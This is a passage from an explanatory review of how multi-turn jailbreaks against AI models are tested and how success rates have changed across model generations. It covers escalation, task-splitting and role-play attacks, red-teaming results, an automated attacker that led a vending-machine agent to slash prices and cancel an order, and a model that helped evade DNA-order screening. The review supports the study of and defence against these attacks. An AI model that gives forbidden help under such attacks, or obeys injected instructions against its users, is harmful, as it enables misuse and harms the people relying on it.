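# Trends in multi-turn jailbreak success across successive generations of AI models

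## How conversational attacks on AI models are tested and scored

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer has trained or configured it to refuse, such as writing abusive messages or explaining how to make weapons. A multi-turn jailbreak uses a conversation instead of a single message. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

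Models learn dangerous knowledge along with everything else, so developers have to teach them to refuse. A model that has learned chemistry, for example, can explain hazardous reactions as well as harmless ones. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the result of teaching refusal as a gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

Two kinds of safeguards protect AI models against jailbreaks. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the model. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that run around the model, such as a classifier that reads the exchange and blocks a harmful reply before the user sees it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that stress-tests leading models, lists both among the most common safeguards and adds that some companies also try to detect and ban malicious users.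 Companies increasingly combine these safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with the parameters can switch off the surrounding monitors and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, cheaply remove the trained refusals too. The developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. A success rate for an open-weight model therefore nearly always measures attacks against model-level safeguards alone, while a rate for a commercial chatbot may also reflect the filters, depending on how the testers connected to it.

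A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a model across a wide range of forbidden requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher who tests models for the institute, likens it to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, and contrasts this with a model that once said something toxic. Most multi-turn tests count successes one request at a time, so a model can score badly even if no one has found a universal jailbreak for it.

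### What changes when an attack becomes a conversation

In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one message and the tester judges the model's reply. A multi-turn attack runs over several messages, and the attacker usually adapts each one to the model's last reply. Some attackers start with a harmless related topic and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, building on the model's earlier answers. Others use what they learn from a refusal to reframe the request. Attackers can also split a task into parts that each look harmless, even across separate conversations, and put the answers together afterwards. Real attacks often combine these methods.

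In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by how the attacker distributes the harmful intent, then examine how much a monitor would need to read to notice it. To detect gradual escalation, a monitor often needs to read the whole conversation. When a task is split across sessions, even a monitor that reads every conversation in full will miss the attack unless it can link one conversation to another. They conclude that safety checks confined to single messages are structurally insufficient.

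That seems right for split tasks, where no single reply has to contain anything objectionable. It is less clear for escalation, which normally ends in an openly harmful reply that an output filter can still catch.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, tested the effect of format alone by sending attacks with identical content to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, either as one message or split across several. Average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations, but the attacks that succeeded often differed between the two formats. Of the successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, some attacks worked only as a single message and none worked only as a conversation. The conversations followed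 a fixed script, so the experiment doesn't test whether attackers do better by reacting to the model's replies, as most people would expect.

### A test from start to finish

A test begins with a list of forbidden requests. Many researchers use the same public collections, chiefly AdvBench and HarmBench, which cover topics such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical or biological harm. The testers then choose a target model and fix its settings, including whether any filters are running. The attacker may be a person typing into a chat window or another language model that receives the forbidden request as its goal and writes the messages.

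Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, write the exchange down compactly. At turn *t* the attacker sends a message *q*ₜ, and the target model *M* produces a reply that depends on that message and on the history *H* of everything before it:

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

A judge, either a person or a model, then scores the reply against the original request. In the version that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues give, the attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold at any turn up to the limit *N*, and otherwise fails. The tester chooses the threshold, the limit and the retry rules. In many set-ups, an attacker who meets a refusal may withdraw the message, which also removes the refusal from the target's history, and try a different one.

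The experimenter tells the judge which forbidden request the attacker was pursuing, whereas a monitor in a real product has to infer the user's purpose from the conversation.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Zhang and colleagues compute it over requests, so a model that complies with 80 of 160 requests scores 50%, however many conversations each took. Others count attempts or conversations. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models in 2026 using 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, and a success rate measures something different depending on which of those totals is the denominator. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, recommends that every multi-turn test report at least its maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between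 trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

A careful test also measures how often a model gives unsafe replies when nobody is attacking it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from a consortium that sets industry benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, once in plain form and once rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. People labelled a share of the replies, and the team calibrated its automated judges against those labels. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The baseline rate was therefore well over half of the rate under attack. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. This benchmark covers only single-turn attacks, so its figures cannot be compared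 directly with the conversational ones below, but few of the multi-turn studies have as explicit a baseline.

The literature has no agreed definition of a model generation. The most workable one is a successor that a developer releases under a new main name or number, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 after Claude 2 and Meta did with Llama 3 after Llama 2. This definition excludes new filters placed in front of an old model and dated updates within one version, although such updates can change refusal behaviour. Some comparisons use release dates instead. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, which may or may not come from the same developer. Such a comparison tracks the best available protection, which can improve without any single company's models improving.

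### Why the number of attempts matters

Language models produce their replies partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

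1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model breaks on 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 2% and 64% for the same model, and both would be correct. Repeated attempts also offset part of any improvement in the model. If the developer halves the break rate to 1%, an attacker with fifty attempts still succeeds about 39% of the time.

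Real attempts are not independent, though, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula gives for the average rate. Differences in difficulty between requests always make it lower. If half the requests on a list never work and the other half work 4% of the time, the average is still 2% per attempt, but after fifty attempts the attacker has broken only about 43% of the list, because repeating the requests that never work doesn't help.

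An attacker who studies each failure and changes approach has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, which raises the overall chance of a break. In a real product, the provider may notice forty-nine failed attempts and close the account, which lowers that chance. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to scale, and a 2% break rate can't be judged nearly safe without knowing how many tries the attacker gets.

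### The first measurements, in 2024

In April 2024, Microsoft's *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented Crescendo, which became the field's standard example of a conversational attack. Crescendo escalates gradually, using messages that look harmless and building on text the model itself has written. USENIX Security accepted the paper for its 2025 conference.

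The team first ran the attack by hand on ten forbidden tasks, with at most four attempts per task. The targets were GPT-4, two versions of Google's Gemini, Claude 2 and Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack succeeded on 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of those 69, the Gemini model completed the task but the service's filter blocked the output, and the team confirmed the jailbreak through an interface without the filter. These two cases count as successes against the model but not against the full system.

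In the automated version of the attack, GPT-4 was both attacker and judge, with a second round of GPT-4 judging to correct the first and human checks on the highest-scoring replies. Each of 50 AdvBench requests got ten independent runs of up to ten rounds. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and the attack succeeded at least once in ten runs on 98% of requests. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. On another 100 requests from HarmBench, the figures against GPT-4 were 63.2% and 91%.

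These pairs of numbers allow a check on the independence assumption. PAIR, an older automated attack that keeps rewriting a single message, succeeded in 40% of runs against GPT-4. If the runs were independent and the requests equally hard, ten runs per request would break more than 99% of the requests, but PAIR broke only 76%. It failed in all ten runs on roughly a quarter of the list, and more runs of the same kind would probably have helped only a little.

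According to the paper's abstract, Crescendo achieves "29-61% higher performance" than rival techniques on GPT-4. These are relative figures, calculated by dividing the actual gaps of 16 to 34 percentage points by Crescendo's own success rate.

Four months later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested four research defences against human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired people who had attacked models professionally. All four defences were applied to the same small open-weight model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model against deliberate disturbances of that activity, and DERTA trains it to break off and refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The models were tested without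 separate filters.

Up to three people had 30 minutes each to attempt a multi-turn jailbreak for each of 240 HarmBench requests, without seeing one another's work. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed a human reviewer and then a GPT-4o classifier. The comparison used six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Defence | Human attackers, multi-turn | Six automated attacks combined |
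|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (from the defence's own paper) |

Human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against CYGNET and LAT, which had reported single-digit success rates under automated single-turn attacks. For LAT, the single-digit figure holds only if each automated attack is counted separately; none exceeded 5.8%. Human attackers succeeded only about half the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The CYGNET figure also depends on a scoring decision. CYGNET cuts off a chat once it detects harm, but the interface the testers used let them carry on. They counted only jailbreaks that came before the cut-off; including later ones would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

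Li, Han and colleagues released the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, after removing the models' replies and any sensitive or export-controlled material. It contains 537 jailbreaks with a total of 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six per jailbreak. More than nine in ten of the successes on HarmBench needed more than one turn.

The gap in the table may not be due entirely to conversation, and the source paper warns against a one-to-one comparison. The human attackers could send several messages, but they also had half an hour at a time and could change tactics. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) partly separated these factors by using an automated attacker. It re-examined circuit breakers, the technique behind RR and CYGNET, which had cut the average success rate of a range of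 unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages, still succeeded 54.2% of the time. A gap therefore appeared without human attackers, although the two figures come from different experiments and the Crescendo runs had many chances to recover from a refusal.

All of these numbers come from early in the record. The 2024 targets were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, plus one small model with experimental defences. Developers have since replaced those models several times and added more layers of protection. Recent results already look different. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four much newer models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

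## The view that models are becoming harder to jailbreak

Most people who argue that jailbreaking is getting harder build or test the newest commercial systems. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that models with the strongest safeguards "are requiring longer, more sophisticated attacks to jailbreak", at least for certain kinds of request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document published with the model, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including across longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of messages or actions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

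Proponents of this view claim that the best-protected systems now take much more effort to break than their predecessors did. They do not claim that jailbreaks have stopped working or that every model has improved. This fits the FAR.AI results, in which only two of the four new models held up.

### Expert time as a measure of robustness

The best-known evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two unnamed systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known flaw in the earlier system. The later system took over 7 hours of expert work, roughly 40 times as long, and required a newly invented attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

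Effort and attack success rate measure different things. Let *S*(*e*) be the share of forbidden requests that an attacker can get answered after spending effort *e*. A success rate fixes the effort in advance, say ten conversations per request, and reports *S*(*e*). The institute instead fixed the result it wanted, a high rate of compliance *s*, and reported the effort needed to reach it:

*T* = the smallest *e* for which *S*(*e*) ≥ *s*

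The two finished attacks performed about equally well, so a tester with unlimited time would have recorded similar success rates for both systems and seen no improvement. If the tester had stopped after an hour, they would have broken only the earlier system and seen a very large improvement.

Time to a break is probably closer to what a defender cares about, because attackers have limited time and skill. But the first person to find a universal jailbreak does most of the work, and others can then copy it until the developer fixes the flaw. A jailbreak for the earlier system was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the work of discovering it. The ratio therefore compares looking up an attack with inventing one, so it is a poor estimate of how much harder the later safeguards are to defeat from scratch. It is a better estimate of what an attacker would have faced at the time, and fixing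 publicly known flaws does help protect a system.

The number also comes from only one comparison, and one lucky idea could have shortened the 7 hours considerably. The comparison also does not isolate multi-turn attacks, because the institute reports how much effort the attacks took but not how many turns they used.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains, and the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in others. Some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, and requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. The 40-fold figure therefore can't be applied to fraud or harassment. The institute also reports large differences between providers, and little sign that greater capability alone makes models better protected.

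The most serious objection is that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Those jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. By that standard, neither system was secure. The comparison is evidence that jailbreaking takes more effort than before, which matters if some attackers can't manage it, but it doesn't show whether a determined expert can still succeed. The institute also points out that a successful jailbreak is an imperfect guide to danger, because its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

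### Multi-turn results in the developers' system cards

Measuring a trend in jailbreak success rates requires running the same test on each model. Developers' system cards are an obvious source because they often report results from the same test for several models.

In Anthropic's multi-turn test, the company's policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric for the relevant risk area and reports the share in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single bad reply fails the conversation. The score is therefore roughly 100% minus the attack success rate, except that a reply can count as inappropriate without giving any forbidden help.

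The table combines results from two Anthropic system cards. The first is the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which also gives figures for the older Opus 4.8. The second is the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. "Bare model" means access through the developers' interface without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation. "Claude.ai" means the same model with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product. Neither column includes the extra filters that run in production.

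| Model | Child safety, bare model | Child safety, Claude.ai | Self-harm, bare model | Self-harm, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 89% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 84% (± 6) | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

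The bare models show no improvement. Child-safety scores fall five points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, within the margins of error, and self-harm scores show no consistent trend. Some of that movement is noise, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model but scored 54% and 58% on the self-harm test.

The system prompt makes a bigger difference than the choice of model. It raised Fable 5.1's scores by 16 points on child safety and 34 points on self-harm. Without a system prompt, no two models in the table differ by more than 11 points on either test.

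Scores with the system prompt look better for the newer models, though the margins of error overlap and the test changed somewhat between cards. Fable 5 scored 96% on both Claude.ai tests in the July card, and 98% and 100% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations.

These tests are also only partly about jailbreaks. Many of the simulated users in the self-harm conversations are people in distress, and a model can fail by responding to them badly. In the other risk areas, which are more relevant to jailbreaks, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 overall but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism when tested without a system prompt. Its reviewers noted that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, a weakness that gradual attacks exploit.

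Results on single messages are similar. Without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies to 97.46% of clearly harmful requests in seven languages, compared with 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so the share of harmful replies roughly doubled, from 2.5% to 5.3%. Most of the latest drop, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail as harm reduction advice. Anthropic says it grades these replies conservatively. Over the same models, refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.35% to zero, so safety may have declined partly because the model became more helpful. The system prompt recovers most of the lost safety, and on Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 99.53% of the time.

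Older Anthropic figures give stronger support to the view that models are becoming harder to jailbreak. In a late-2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic compared three models on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that an older model had handled poorly, which is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with replies it takes to be its own. Opus 4.1 recovered 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. Neither test used filters, and both suggest a large gain in one generation.

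Joining these numbers to the table makes little sense, because the scores are comparable only within a single batch of tests. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% on multi-turn self-harm conversations, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, and links the gain to updated graders that checked for new kinds of failure. A combined series would rise from 56% to 86%, fall to 64%, rise to 94% and then drop to between 54% and 69% for the models of summer 2026. Some of that last drop may be real, since Anthropic acknowledged regressions on self-harm conversations when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but there is no way to tell how much.

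OpenAI warns about the same problem in its own cards. Scores from an older card generally can't be compared with new ones because policies, graders and datasets change, so OpenAI reruns current tests on earlier models. For Astra, it ran two kinds of jailbreak test, both on the model without the filters used in production.

One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse. Much of that gap exists, as OpenAI says, because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. A model may also have learned the style of the attacks in its training, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

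OpenAI's multi-turn test is more persuasive. The attackers probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns, so unlike a fixed list, they aren't tied to an older model's weaknesses. OpenAI scores the worst case over *n* attempts, so a model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them, and it can't do well just by refusing most of the time. Astra improved on earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones used in training.

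This is probably the best evidence that a model itself, and not only the software around it, has become harder to jailbreak through conversation. However, the evidence comes from the model's developer, OpenAI, which derived the attackers from its own internal exercises. Not every OpenAI release has brought progress, either. On an earlier set of tests for disallowed content, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

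### GPT-Red and training against an automated attacker

OpenAI credits much of its recent progress to training against AI-generated attacks. Its paper *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model that the company uses only internally and trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

OpenAI trains GPT-Red through self-play, in which two sides improve by competing. OpenAI builds a realistic scenario and specifies what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker may control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a valid failure. A varied group of defender models trains at the same time. They earn rewards for both resisting the attack and completing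 their original task, so they can't succeed by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also successfully attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell, also for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

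GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol resisted it much better. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which plants a false entry in the model's reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

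GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its resistance to GPT-Red partly reflects how well it learned to resist that particular attacker. OpenAI reduced this problem by measuring success rates in environments kept out of training, but it used the same attacker. A test of the next model, Astra, by Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI models against attacks, is more informative. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards switched on. This is a clear improvement, but attacks still succeeded far more often than one would expect from the figure of 0.05%.

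Almost all of this concerns prompt injection, which differs from a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page, and the user is usually the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants forbidden help. OpenAI's earlier paper on automated attackers, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats the two as separate applications because their goals differ. A jailbreak is meant to produce seriously unsafe output, while an injection can be meant to produce anything the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language.

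Direct prompt injection falls somewhere in between. The user tries to override the instructions of the company running the model, but those instructions may have nothing to do with safety. A model that has learned to rank instructions by their source will resist such attempts, and the skill may carry over to some jailbreaks. It is less obviously useful against a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions, because they don't conflict with any earlier instructions.

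OpenAI has since also used GPT-Red for jailbreaks, as one of the attackers that produced the fixed set of prompts in the Astra tests. But according to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a summary of the company's announcement and press coverage, OpenAI concedes that multi-turn and image-based attacks still need human testers. The published GPT-Red results are therefore good evidence that large-scale adversarial training can make a model more resistant to attack, but weak evidence about multi-turn misuse.

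### Which defences developers added

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress it saw to additional layers of defence at several companies. It cites better safety training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment; better monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers; and a greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

Older safety training mostly showed a model examples of requests to refuse. Deliberative Alignment teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policy and trains it to work through the relevant rules before replying. This should help with unfamiliar attacks, because the model can apply a rule to a request unlike any in its training. In a long conversation, the model can also consider where the exchange is heading, not just how the latest message is worded. For Astra, OpenAI also added training that lets the company make the model more cautious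 with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Constitutional Classifiers work outside the main model. Anthropic writes down which content is allowed and which is forbidden, uses a language model to generate many examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. The classifiers check the user's messages and the model's replies, and can block a reply while the model is still writing it.

Such filters can catch gradual escalation at the final reply, but not a task split across conversations. Developers have started to monitor for that as well. OpenAI says that, besides blocking unsafe answers during generation, it runs GPT-5.6 with automated systems that look for patterns across conversations "that would not be clear from any single moment".

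Repair is the least visible of these defences and may explain much of the rise in expert time. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using automated attackers to find and patch flaws in its browser agent before criminals could use them. For Astra, the company also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its fixes still worked. Anthropic made a more public repair in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the models had returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Because that figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, it shows how well the company can fix a flaw but not how many others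 remain.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 give some idea of how well the combined layers resist attack. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model on cybersecurity tasks and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A second contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which tried to extract information through chat, got useful answers to 2 of 200 queries, both on subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses.

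The 74 hours without a universal jailbreak can't be compared directly with the institute's seven, because the domain, testers and tasks all differ, and Anthropic hired the contractors. In four sessions, the Trajectory Labs testers produced an exploit by giving Fable 5.1 parts of the task that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results on their own. That may well be true, but the filters still failed to detect the purpose of requests whose parts were individually permitted.

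The tests also show little change between neighbouring versions. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own automated test, in which an attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model and can rewind the conversation after a refusal. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, and says the classifiers will keep blocking some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, again with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around the publicly available model.

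### Whether the gain is in the model or in the filters

If most of the progress comes from filters, a product can become harder to jailbreak while the underlying model's own resistance stays the same or declines. Something like this nearly happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026.

For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested one variant of the model with the system-level biology classifiers switched off, others with the full production safeguards, and one with neither kind of biological safeguard. One test asks an AI agent to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this test even with the classifiers off, but the first classifier-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them.

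In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio acknowledges that this can reduce the direct risk, but notes that the same help could transfer to a harmful sequence. System-level filters blocked every request to all the production variants.

SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request with the classifiers off. The episode supports the optimists on one point, since an outside test found a serious regression and the developer fixed it before release. It also shows that a trend in product-level results could easily hide such a regression, because tests of the production version alone would have shown 100% refusal both before and after the fix.

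SecureBio didn't try to disguise its requests, so the 2.1% figure doesn't directly measure how well the model resists jailbreaks by a skilled attacker. If anything, the result is more worrying because no attack was needed. The test covered one narrow task and doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that the original GPT-6 Astra resisted multi-turn attackers better than its predecessors. But it does undermine the assumption that a successor will automatically keep such gains.

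SecureBio's earlier work also suggests that high scores usually depend on more than one layer of safeguards. Its BioTIER test measures whether models refuse high-risk biology questions and answer benign ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the benign ones correctly. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with filters.

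It makes little difference to an ordinary chatbot user which layer stops a jailbreak, but it matters a good deal for customers whom a developer trusts with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5.1, for instance, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with some safeguards relaxed, and SecureBio gives trusted access as one reason to keep refusals in the model itself. The layer matters even more for open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters. The UK AI Security Institute has seen much less progress with those models.

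## The view that long conversations still defeat every model

Many independent testers of AI models see much less progress. They argue that a patient attacker can still persuade any model to give forbidden help, and that new models are about as easy to jailbreak as the ones they replace. One success against each model is enough to establish the first claim, but the second requires running the same test on a model and its successor.

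Cisco has published the largest body of evidence for this view. It tested open-weight models in 2025 and closed models in 2026, and concluded that vulnerability to multi-turn attacks is "a structural property of the current frontier" for both kinds of model.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models from five developers. Each model got 2,006 single-turn prompts. Cisco also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The success rate is the share of those multi-turn attacks in which the attacker reached its goal.

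| Model | Developer | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.53% |
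| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.89% |

Every model gave way to some of the attacks, though the highest rate is eleven times the lowest.

Single-turn results predicted these multi-turn results poorly. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on single messages, 2.19% and 2.74%, but differed by more than 13 percentage points in conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% on single messages to 73.35% in conversation. Amazon's three models did worse on single messages than in conversation.

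Cisco sorts the attacks into five types of strategy. Three are gradual escalation (Crescendo), reframing after a refusal, and splitting a task into parts. The others are role-play, which gives the model a persona to adopt, and contextual ambiguity, which hides the purpose of a request behind a misleading setting. Across all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. For each type, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points, so success depended far more on the model than on the strategy.

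Cisco's earlier figures for open-weight models weaken the case that Crescendo, the best-known attack of 2024, came last because developers have learned to stop it. Averaged over eight models, all five attack families had success rates between about 62% and 66%, and role-play, the most effective strategy against closed models, was the least effective. If the weakness depended on one trick, the same strategy would probably have led in both studies.

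The headline rates also mix very different kinds of harm. The topics on Cisco's public leaderboard, which uses the same five strategies, run from biological weapons and ransomware to workplace bias, coded profanity and song piracy. In the May study, among topics with at least 50 attacks, success rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, with "branded content" at 48.00%. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% therefore doesn't show how often the model gives out weapons advice. Most topics got only about five attacks per model, too few to give a separate rate for weapons.

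The largest effect in the study came from turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a request before it replies. This cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Conley and Chang point out that people who use a product built on the model may never know whether reasoning is on.

Turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate against Grok, so the weakness is not a fixed feature of the model. But even with reasoning on, attackers succeeded more than 40% of the time, the third-highest rate in the table.

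### Newer models against the ones they replaced

Conley and Chang call their work a snapshot and do not claim to measure a trend. However, their 15 models include four pairs in which one model succeeds another from the same developer, and they tested both models in each pair with the same setup.

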